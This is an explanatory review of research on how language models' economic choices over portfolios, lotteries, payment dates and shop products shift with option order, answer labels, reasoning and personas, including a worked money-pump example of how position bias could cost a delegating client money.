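# How language models' economic choices change with prompt wording, option order, answer format and assigned persona

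## What a stable economic choice requires

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers a written prompt by producing more text. People increasingly let these programs make decisions about money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, mention models that negotiate for a client, gather the information behind lending decisions and advise households on saving. Researchers test the models with experiments that economists designed for people, such as choices between lotteries, portfolios, products or ways of dividing a sum. The answers often change when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as the order of the options. To judge how serious that is, we need to know what a consistent chooser would do and how a model produces an answer.

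### Preference, utility and revealed preference

In economics, a preference is a ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher, for whatever reason. A utility function represents the ranking by giving every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 20, 300 represent the same preferences. For risky options, economists usually average the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and call the result expected utility. The spacing of the numbers then matters too, because it determines how much risk the chooser will accept.

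Nobody can see a ranking, but anybody can see a choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working backwards from one to the other, an approach that economists call revealed preference. A choice can reveal a quantity as well as an order. Buchanan and Foster ask models to choose between portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% (a measure of how widely returns scatter around their average), and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. They suppose that a portfolio has the value

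$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2$$

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the risk-aversion parameter, which sets how much expected return the chooser gives up to avoid risk. A is then worth 5 − 125β and B is worth 12 − 544β. A chooser who takes A must have a β above 7/419, about 0.017, and one who takes B must have a β below that. Several hundred such pairs narrow the number down. The estimates for Buchanan and Foster's twelve models run from 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B), and any value in that range favours B.

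This assumes that the model chose by comparing the portfolios. If it took A because A came first, the 0.017 does not measure a preference. Before inferring a preference from a set of choices, economists therefore check whether the choices are consistent, mainly by using four requirements.

### Four consistency requirements

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. For example, someone who prefers $100 today to $120 in a month, and $120 in a month to $150 in a year, should take $100 today over $150 in a year. Without transitivity no utility function exists, because it would have to rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Tversky and Kahneman add in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that transitivity is also nearly enough by itself to guarantee a utility function. Economists often score a whole set of budget choices with the critical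 cost efficiency index (CCEI), which reaches its maximum of 1 when some utility function fits the choices perfectly.

Description invariance requires that a choice stay the same when only the wording of the options changes. A bonus of $60 after tax is the same as a bonus of $100 less $40 tax, so a worker who accepts a rival offer under one wording should accept it under the other. Tversky and Kahneman observe that theories of choice mostly assume invariance without stating it. They also think it is harder to give up than transitivity. Theorists had already built models that drop transitivity, some to allow for regret, and those models kept invariance.

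Procedure invariance requires that different ways of asking, such as choosing, pricing or rating, reveal the same preference. According to *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006), this means that if you would choose lottery ticket A over ticket B, your minimum selling price for A should be higher than for B. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a pair of bets used in a Las Vegas casino. The first gives 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The second gives 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, so the choice depends mainly on whether a likely win or a large one is more attractive. Yet 87% of the gamblers who chose the first bet set a higher price on the second, which violates procedure invariance.

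Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of the first two unchanged. If someone takes $50 today twice as often as $60 next month, those odds should stay at two to one when $40 next month, which is worse than both, is added. The test is fair only if the added option is a poor one, because a near-copy of the $60 payment could reasonably draw choices away from the original, whereas the $40 payment gives no reason to reconsider the first two.

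### How a language model produces a choice

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here *u* is a token's logit, the sum runs over the model's entire vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

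Buchanan and Foster turn this process into an economic choice by ending their prompt with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token is the answer, A or B. Dividing one probability by the other makes the sum disappear:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(u_A - u_B)/\tau}$$

The odds of answering A rather than B depend only on the temperature and on the logit gap, the difference between the two labels' logits. If the gap is 1 in favour of A and no other token has any weight, the model answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. In practice, other tokens get some of the probability, and Meta's Llama 3.1 (70B) gave them about a quarter.

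Economists had this formula before there were language models. In a theory that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972, a person's utility for each option has a fixed part and a random part. If the random part follows a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities follow softmax exactly. Buchanan and Foster prove this match. Researchers have to estimate the fixed part from choices when they study people, but they can read the logits directly from an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its internal numbers. For closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Buchanan and Foster instead ask the same question 20 to 50 times and count the answers.

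A model can match McFadden's formula and still choose inconsistently. Within a single prompt, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives hold automatically, because any three logits have an order and the odds of A against B depend only on their two logits. But adding a third option means writing a new prompt, for which the model computes every logit afresh. The two requirements therefore constrain the model only across prompts, where the gap between two options' logits must depend on the options and nothing else. Looking only at one-token answers also leaves out a source of randomness. A reasoning model samples hundreds or thousands of tokens of written reasoning before it answers, and chance can affect each of them.

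### Three reasons why two prompts get different answers

Because a model chooses each option with some probability, it can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. A model that picks A 70% of the time will give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs. Repeating the prompt reduces this sampling noise, but slowly. If two prompts both have a true rate of 70% and each is run 100 times, the observed rates will still differ by more than 13 points about one time in twenty.

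Averaging over more runs does not remove a systematic response to a surface feature, such as a higher logit for whichever option is listed first. How much this response changes the answers depends on how close the options were to begin with. If a rewording shifts the logit gap by 0.4 against A, an initial gap of 0.2 in A's favor becomes −0.2, and the share of A answers at temperature 1 falls from 55% to 45%. If the initial gap was 3, the share falls from 95% to 93%. Near temperature zero, the same rewording reverses every answer in the first case and none in the second. Running a model at temperature zero therefore removes sampling noise but not the sensitivity to surface features, and it can hide that sensitivity when the initial gap is large.

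A model's choice may also change because the second prompt presents a different decision. For example, a model may reasonably switch from recommending a riskier fund to a safer one when told that the money is for next month's rent. Researchers can introduce such a difference unintentionally. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether more information weakens the effect of wording by letting models open extra information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Most of the extra details counted against the gamble, so part of the apparent gain in stability may be an ordinary response to those details.

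Repeating one prompt many times measures noise, but separating the effect of a particular kind of wording from general instability requires a comparison. *Framing Matters* (2026) makes one for six model families, counting how often answers flipped under a light paraphrase and under a deliberate change of framing. Value-laden framing produced flips 21 percentage points more often than paraphrase did, and changing the time span described produced them 9 points more often. A more vivid narrative produced no more flips than paraphrase. The study treats the paraphrase rate as the model's own instability, which is fair for its purpose, but a paraphrase also changes the wording, so this baseline mixes chance with sensitivity to wording. Only repeated runs of an unaltered prompt would separate the two.

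### When a change is irrelevant

A changed answer counts as a failure if the change to the prompt affects neither what the options deliver nor what the person delegating the choice wants. Lowering a fund's return from 12% to 11% changes what the option delivers, and mentioning that the client retires next year changes what the client wants from it, so a model may reasonably choose differently in either case.

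Reordering the options, relabeling them or paraphrasing the prompt faithfully changes neither the options nor the client. A fund does not earn more because it is listed as Option A. The one exception is a list presented as a ranking, such as a page of search results, where position gives the reader information. Asking for a price instead of a choice also leaves the options and the client unchanged.

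Researchers disagree about whether a stable choice may depend on wording in terms of gains or losses, because the wording can hint at further facts. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call two descriptions logically equivalent if the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other, and information equivalent only if they also give the listener the same clues. For example, people award a larger budget to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. People are more likely to mention a team's successes when the team is strong, so the wording is some evidence about the team, and a listener can reasonably use it. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, allows a chooser to treat two descriptions differently if, for all the chooser knows, they concern different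 things or circumstances, and if that difference would justify a different evaluation. A customer who has tried on a dress and rates its fit higher on hearing that Givenchy made it fails the second condition, because the label adds nothing to what she already knows about the fit.

The hint defence works better for judgments of a single team or treatment than for a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. In the standard experiment, both options are worded as gains or both as losses, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown how such wording could hint in favour of the sure sum. For these choices they argue instead that preferences may be incomplete. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. If preferences are similarly imprecise about two options, so that neither is better, choosing differently under different wordings is not a mistake.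 The chooser may well not be irrational, then, but this is less reassuring to a client who has delegated the decision, because whoever words the prompt determines the choice.

A persona is a character, occupation or demographic identity that the prompt tells the model to adopt, and it may or may not be a good reason for a different choice. "You are advising a widow who lives on a small pension" describes the client's finances, so a more cautious answer is appropriate. "You are a cheerful assistant called Max" has no bearing on anyone's finances and should not change the recommended portfolio. Many personas in experiments are ambiguous. "You are a 60-year-old farmer" may be a request to imitate farmers or a statement about whose money it is, and the prompt often does not make clear which.

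### How a trader profits from an unstable chooser

Philosophers and economists have long argued that inconsistent preferences cost money. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. His dean charges him $20 for each swap, first from A to C, then from C to B, and finally from B back to A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

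A language model can lose money in the same way with only two options and no circular ranking, if the trader controls how the offer looks. Take a model that manages a client's savings and holds fund A, and let the numbers be invented. Its logits favour A over B by 0.2, so the two are almost equal. Whichever option the prompt lists first gains 1 logit, which is a position bias. Each dollar of fee takes 0.1 off the logit of the swap. The trader offers to exchange A for B for $1 and lists the exchange first. The swap trails by 0.2 for the fund and 0.1 for the fee and gains 1 for its position, so it leads by 0.7. Once the model holds B, the trader offers A back, again for $1 and again in first place, and that swap leads by 1.1. The client's losses over 100 such offers come to:

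| | Temperature near 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | $0 | about $47 |
| Position bias of 1 logit, swap listed first | $100 | about $71 |

At temperature 1, the model loses money even without position bias, because it is nearly indifferent and chooses partly at random, so it accepts about half of all offers, each for a fee. Position bias adds to the loss. Near temperature zero, position bias causes the entire loss, and the client pays the fee every time because the model makes no random refusals.

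The trader can charge more than $1. Near temperature zero, the model will pay just under $8 to move from A to B and just under $12 to move back, or nearly $20 for the round trip. The $20 limit is twice the position bias converted into dollars. The model's real preference for A doesn't affect the total, because it lowers the first payment by as much as it raises the second. The preference protects the client only if it is larger than the position bias, because the model then refuses the first swap.

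The usual objection to money pumps is that anyone who foresees the whole sequence will decline to start. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this for the simple version but gives a sequence that exploits even a chooser with foresight. The professor still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but now he can pay a little at the start to keep A for good. If he refuses, he can take B for good, and if he refuses that too, he can exchange A for C. He knows he would take C at the last step, so he would take B at the middle step, since he prefers B to C. His first choice is therefore between paying to keep A and ending up with B, so he pays for something he already had. The objection is even weaker when a language model receives each offer in a fresh session, as is common, because the model has no record of earlier trades and no basis for anticipating later ones. A model that keeps a log of its trades could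 at least notice that it was back where it began.

Buchanan and Foster looked for circular rankings among sets of three portfolios and found few. Of the sets that could reveal a cycle, 96% to 100% were consistent for eleven of their models, and 86% were consistent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. However, they calculated these figures after averaging each pair over both orders of presentation. Averaging is the right way to learn what a model prefers, but it removes the order effects that the trader in the example exploits.

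A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them all. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to measure a related kind of incoherence, reporting the profit available from betting against models' stock forecasts. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. Its answers contradicted one another enough to yield an average profit of $2.07 for every $1,000 staked, of which rounding in the answers could explain at most 5 cents. The profit was at least $1 per $1,000 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least $10 in six.

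## Option order and answer labels in choices between lotteries, portfolios and payment dates

The trader in the last example profited from a hypothetical position bias of 1 logit. Buchanan and Foster measured actual position biases, some of them larger. In June 2026 they gave the same portfolio choices to twelve models. Seven were open-weight, listed here with their sizes in billions of parameters: Google's Gemma 2 (9B) and Gemma 4 (31B), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B) and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B and 14B). The five closed models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. None of the five is its developer's best model today. All twelve answered with a single token and wrote no reasoning first.

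### Every pair in both orders

The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, because any risk-averse chooser would pick the same one. From the remaining pairs, they chose those that would give the most precise estimates, 680 for the open-weight models and 400 for the closed ones. They counterbalanced option order by showing each pair twice, swapping Option A and Option B the second time.

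They also paired each of the 170 portfolios with itself. A model without position bias should split its probability evenly between A and B in these pairs. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest, with an average split of 58 to 42. Seven of the twelve models (both Qwen 3 models, Gemma 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) gave one label more than 99% of the probability on average. The open-weight models favoured the first option, except for Gemma 4.

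### Separating position from preference

Buchanan and Foster suppose that the logit gap between the labels A and B has two sources, the place of the options and their worth:

$$\text{logit gap} = \alpha + \kappa\,(\Delta\mu - \beta\,\Delta R)$$

Here Δμ is A's expected return minus B's, and ΔR is A's second moment minus B's, where R = σ² + μ². As before, β is the risk-aversion parameter. The number κ converts utility into logits, so when κ is high, a small difference in value changes the logits a lot. The position term α is the logit gap in favour of Option A when the two portfolios are worth the same.

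Write D for the whole second part, κ(Δμ − βΔR). Swapping the portfolios reverses the sign of D, because what was A's advantage is now B's. It leaves α alone, because Option A still comes first. The two presentations therefore give

$$g_1 = \alpha + D, \qquad g_2 = \alpha - D$$

and half their difference, (g₁ − g₂)/2, is D, the part that depends on the portfolios. Half their sum is α. The correction works pair by pair, so α may differ from one pair of portfolios to the next. It only has to be the same in both presentations of a given pair.

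Qwen 3 (14B), for example, has estimates of α = 1.383, κ = 0.632 and β = 0.0033. A safer portfolio with an 8% return and a 15% standard deviation has a second moment of 289, so its utility is 8 − 0.95 = 7.05. A riskier portfolio with a 10% return and a 25% standard deviation has a second moment of 725, so its utility is 10 − 2.39 = 7.61. The model therefore values the riskier portfolio more by 0.56 points, or 0.35 logits after multiplying by κ.

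Being listed first adds 1.383 to a portfolio's logit gap over the other, and the gap corrected for order favours the riskier portfolio by 0.355. When the safer portfolio comes first, the gap is 1.383 − 0.355, or about 1.03, in its favour, and the model picks it with probability 0.74 at temperature 1. When the riskier portfolio comes first, the gap is 1.383 + 0.355, or about 1.74, in its favour, and the model picks it with probability 0.85.

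A researcher who used only one order would misjudge the model's attitude to risk. These two portfolios are equally good for someone whose β is 2/436, or 0.0046. A researcher who always listed the safer portfolio first would see the model choose it 74% of the time and conclude that β is above 0.0046. With the order reversed, the researcher would conclude that β is below 0.0046.

Averaging answers over both option orders corrects for order effects less accurately than averaging logits. At temperature 1, the model chooses the riskier portfolio 26% of the time when it is listed second and 85% when it is listed first. These average to 56%, whereas averaging the logits implies 59%. Near temperature zero, the model always chooses whichever portfolio comes first, so the average is exactly 50% and the model appears indifferent despite its modest preference for the riskier portfolio.

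### When order decides the answer

The model's likelier answer is the same slot in both presentations if α + D and α − D have the same sign, and that happens exactly when

$$|\kappa\,(\Delta\mu - \beta\,\Delta R)| < |\alpha|$$

Order therefore determines the choice when the difference in utility, converted into logits, is smaller than the position term, α. Dividing α by κ expresses the bias in points of risk-adjusted return, meaning expected return minus the model's own penalty for risk. For Qwen 3 (14B), this is 1.383/0.632, or about 2.2, so listing a portfolio first has the same effect as adding about 2.2 points to its annual risk-adjusted return.

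The table gives this figure for the seven open-weight models. Its last two columns show how often a model chose the same slot in both presentations, so that the layout determined the choice. Buchanan and Foster counted this on 180 pairs of each type per model.

| Model | α | κ | Value of the favoured place, in points of return | Settled by position: real trade-offs | Settled by position: near-equal utility |
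|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.383 | 0.632 | 2.2 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.305 | 0.311 | 1.0 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | −0.573 | 1.482 | 0.4 (second place) | 4% | 36% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.384 | 0.098 | 3.9 | 9% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.717 | 0.249 | 2.9 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.172 | 0.039 | 4.5 | 14% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.590 | 0.162 | 3.6 | 15% | 59% |
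| All seven | | | | 14% | 42% |

Option order can have a large effect relative to return even when α is small. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the smallest α in the table, but its κ is so low that differences between portfolios also barely move its logits. As a result, being listed first offsets a larger difference in return for this model than for any other.

Position determined the choice in none of the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. The average corrected gap in these pairs was 6.1 logits, far larger than any position term. It fell to 4.2 for trade-offs, in which a higher return comes with higher risk, and to 1.8 for pairs that the fitted formula rates as equal. The gap for these equal-rated pairs would be zero if the formula described the models perfectly. The preferences it misses explain why position determined the choice in only 42% of them.

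Position bias can change which investment a model chooses, although Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that it has "no economic consequence" because it appears only between identical portfolios, where either answer buys the same thing. The counts above, from their own appendix, show that the layout of the prompt determined the choice in one out of seven real trade-offs. Portfolios of nearly equal utility can be quite different investments, like the two in the example. The harm is limited to preferences worth less than α/κ, but 2.2 or 4.5 points a year is a high limit when every return on the grid lies between 2% and 18%.

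The estimates of α are averages, and for some models α varies widely between sets of portfolio pairs. Buchanan and Foster re-estimated α on ten random samples of pairs. Most models' estimates stayed about the same, but Qwen 3 (8B)'s went from 0.305 to about −0.99, so it favours the first option on one set of pairs and the second on another. The formula also fails at exact ties. With α = 1.383, Qwen 3 (14B) should pick the first of two identical portfolios 80% of the time, but it gives the first more than 99.9% of the probability. For a model like this, the inequality understates how strongly order determines the choice when the options are very close.

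*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study that fits utility functions to models' stated preferences, interprets order effects more charitably, as the way a model expresses indifference when the prompt forces it to choose. A person with no preference might alternate, whereas GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders. In support, the study reports that utility functions fit much better after averaging over both orders, which turns two opposite choices into a 50–50 split. But averaging would improve the fit just as well if position were hiding a weak preference, as in the Qwen example, where the preference is 0.35 logits and the position effect is 1.38. Researchers can use logits to distinguish the two cases in an open-weight model, but not if they only have a closed model's answers near temperature zero.

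Multiple-choice questions with many options follow a similar pattern. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured how strongly a model favoured each option when shown alone, then shuffled the full list. The order mostly affected which of the few options it already ranked highest the model chose. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who also suggested that models are sensitive to order when they are unsure between their top two or three choices.

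### Payment dates and deadlines

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested 30 models, from a Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also told the model to choose what would bring the greatest benefit within a stated period, from one month to fifty years. The prompts used eight descriptions of the situation, two sets of answer labels and both option orders, for a total of 960 prompts per model.

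The deadline sometimes makes one answer correct. If the money is needed within two years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. The table shows how often four of the models gave the same answer in both orders. The two Qwen models are the same size and both answered without reasoning, but Alibaba trained the second specifically to answer that way.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
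|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 31% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

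For most model families, option order mattered most at deadlines of one to five years. In this range, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the later payment about half the time because it took whichever option came first in almost every pair. Raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. When the deadline exactly matched one of the payment dates, order had no effect on this model's choices.

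Indifference is a poor explanation for these flips, because the options are not close in value when one of them misses the deadline. More plausibly, the model did not work out which payment would arrive in time, so the logit gap, which should have been large, was close to zero and the order of the options decided the answer. An order effect can therefore mean either that a model values two options about equally or that it has not done the calculation that would distinguish them.

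Larger models were also sensitive to option order in some conditions. When the prompt gave no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time if the $20,000 was listed first and 17% of the time if the later payment was listed first. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 100% to 23%. Both favoured the second option, so their overall rates of 55% and 62% for the later payment are poor measures of patience. Converting Sonnet's two rates into log-odds and applying the correction from the portfolio study gives a position term of about 2.2 logits and a remaining preference of about 0.6 logits for the later payment. This estimate is rough because it treats 48 different prompts in each order as one repeated question.

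Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 96% of the time in one order and 92% in the other. GPT-5.4 was almost as consistent until the deadlines were very long. With a fifty-year deadline, switching the order changed its answer in 27% of pairs, even though both payments would arrive in time and the earlier $20,000 would have to grow by more than 18% a year to match even the smallest later payment.

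Option order still affects newer models when they must answer immediately. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update to them should improve, and allowed them to answer only with a letter. Swapping the order changed the winner in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6-Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. That question involves no money, and the size of an order effect in one task poorly predicts its size in another. Order barely affected Gemma 4 (31B) on that question, but when the model chose between two identical portfolios, it gave one label nearly all the probability.

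### Letters and places

In the portfolio study, Option A always came first, so α could reflect a preference for the first position, the letter A, or both. Swapping the portfolios cancels the combined effect, so it does not bias the estimates of κ and β.

Two studies of money choices suggest that label letters matter little. Buchanan and Foster used randomly selected tokens as labels and saw no meaningful difference in their results. This is unsurprising for the estimates of risk aversion, because the correction removes any bias toward a label along with the bias toward a position. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the labels from a and b to x and y. Most models gave the same answers at deadlines of six months and ten years, but answers varied somewhat between one and five years, where option order also affected choices. Changing the labels had practically no effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507,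 while changing the order could move its choices by up to 100 percentage points. However, because this test replaces both letters at once, it would miss a model that favors a over b and x over y.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) varied the letter and position of each option separately, using a two-player game instead of a lottery. The players simultaneously choose one of two actions, and one player earns more if the actions match while the other earns more if they differ. The actions were labelled with neutral letters, J and F, K and Q, or W and Z. Each action had each letter and appeared in each position equally often, giving twelve versions of each question. When the models answered immediately, Gemma 4 (31B) chose the action listed first 78% of the time. Two other models reacted strongly to the letters. Qwen3.8 (27B) chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was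 labelled J than when it was labelled F, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W.

An option's letter can affect a model's choice as much as its position does, and which has the larger effect depends on the model and perhaps on the letters. Research outside economics is also divided. *Bits or permutations?* cites earlier work that named the labels A to D as a main cause of position bias in multiple-choice tests. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) numbered long lists in reverse, and the models still favoured items near the start. To separate the two effects, an experiment with two options needs four versions of each question, covering each letter assignment in each order.

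### Reasoning before the choice

Buchanan and Foster tested whether writing out its reasoning makes a model less sensitive to option order. They told four small models to explain their reasoning before answering. The position term grew in three of them and changed sign in the fourth.

| Model | α, immediate answer | α, reasoning first | In points of return, immediate | In points of return, reasoning first |
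|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 | 1.9 (second place) |

Reasoning also raised κ in all four models, so they responded more sharply to the portfolios. But the last two columns show that α grew faster than κ, so position gained influence relative to the portfolios. For Llama 3.1 (8B), being listed first became worth 14 points of return, nearly the full width of the grid. The reversal in Qwen 3 (8B) is harder to interpret, because this model's α also changed sign between two samples of portfolios without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may justify a choice already determined by position, or that its early sentences may lock in the later ones, but they did not test either idea.

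Models trained to reason react less to option order. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between lotteries, such as a 70% chance of $100, in both orders and ten times each. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly reacted to order, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted strongly. The 360 people who answered the same questions were closer to the reasoning models.

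The two results are compatible, because an 8-billion-parameter chat model told to explain itself is not calculating as DeepSeek-R1 does. The reasoning models in this experiment chose almost exactly as someone who takes the higher average payoff would. The lotteries in each pair had different average payoffs, so calculating them was always enough to decide. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of lotteries, and none of them shows what a reasoning model does when the average payoffs are equal.

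Foster's game tests that case with models from late 2026. In its simplest version, the player who wants to match can win the same two prizes from either action, so the payoffs alone give no reason to prefer one. After reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the first action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. The three open-weight models did so in at least 1,432 of 1,440. When Foster raised the prize for matching on one action to eight times the base amount, all six models chose that action in 95% to 99.7% of replies across versions that listed it first and second.

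Nemotron's replies are a further hint that these models fall back on option order when their own payoffs tie. When Nemotron played the opponent, whose own prizes stay balanced however large the other player's prize becomes, it chose the first-listed action 95.5% of the time. When replies are pooled across both orders, such a model chooses each action about half the time, as would a player who randomised perfectly. Foster could tell the difference only because the replies were sorted by option order, which showed that the model was nearly deterministic within each version of the question and that the even split came from counterbalancing.

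## Position and presentation in purchase choices

Option order can affect purchases more than it can affect choices between two lotteries. A shop page may show eight or more products in rows and columns, and they differ in brand, price, rating and description, so no single calculation determines which is best. Shops also tend to put popular products near the top, so a model may buy from the top row because of the position or because the products there are better.

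Experimenters remove this ambiguity by controlling the position of each product. If they shuffle the products at random before every trial, strong and weak products appear in each position about equally often, so if products are still chosen more often in one position, the position is the cause. If they show several copies of one product, only position can explain an uneven split of choices. With two products, they can counterbalance the order, as the portfolio study did.

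### Eight products on a mock shop page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each page showed eight products from one category in two rows of four. In each trial, a model received a screenshot of the page and a request to pick something suitable for a typical person, then explained its reasoning and put one item in the cart. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products, randomly changing prices, ratings and review counts, and attaching the badges "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" to random products. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none in an extended reasoning mode.

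To the resulting choices they fitted McFadden's formula, which economists call a conditional logit in this use. It gives each product a utility

$$U = \text{row} + \text{column} + \text{badge} + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}) + \beta_r\,\text{rating} + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}) + \theta$$

where θ is a constant for each product that absorbs its brand, description and picture. Softmax over the eight utilities then gives the probability of each purchase. The coefficient for the top row, measured against the bottom row, was 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since e^1.22 is 3.4, moving a product up a row multiplies the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 buys it by 3.4, so a product with a 10% share in the bottom row would have about 27% in the top one. The odds ratios for GPT-4.1 and Gemini are 2.8 and 1.4.

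The models agreed about rows but not about columns. If all eight products were identical, each place should sell 12.5% of the time. The fitted coefficients imply these shares instead:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
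| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

Placing a product in the top left corner triples its share of GPT-4.1's choices but slightly reduces its share of Claude Sonnet 4's. A shop therefore can't correct for position bias by adjusting for a single best position, because the best position depends on the model.

Dividing the row coefficient by the price coefficient expresses the effect of position as an equivalent change in price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the row coefficient is 1.22 and the price coefficient is −1.62, so a seller who moves up a row could raise the price by 113% (a factor of e^(1.22/1.62), or 2.13) without losing sales. The equivalent rise is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

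Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with one correct answer, using eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or better rated. A random pick would fail 87.5% of the time. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest item in 63.7% of trials, GPT-4o in 25.8%, GPT-4.1 in 9.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. With a 10% discount, the failure rate fell to 1.2% for GPT-4.1 but only to 32.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. When one item's rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never missed it. In some failures, the model explained its choice as if all the listings were the same. In others, it mentioned the lower price but dismissed it as a display error or preferred the "standard" price.

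The coefficients describe pages on which products differ in many ways at once, and they predict poorly when the options have a single visible difference. A 1% discount adds only 0.016 to a product's fitted utility, so the formula predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the discounted item from eight otherwise identical ones about 13% of the time. In these tests, the model picked it 99.5% of the time. With only one difference to go on, it behaves as if it were following a rule such as "take the cheapest", and placement in the top row, which had offset a doubling of the price, no longer matters.

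### Updates, instructions and plain data lists

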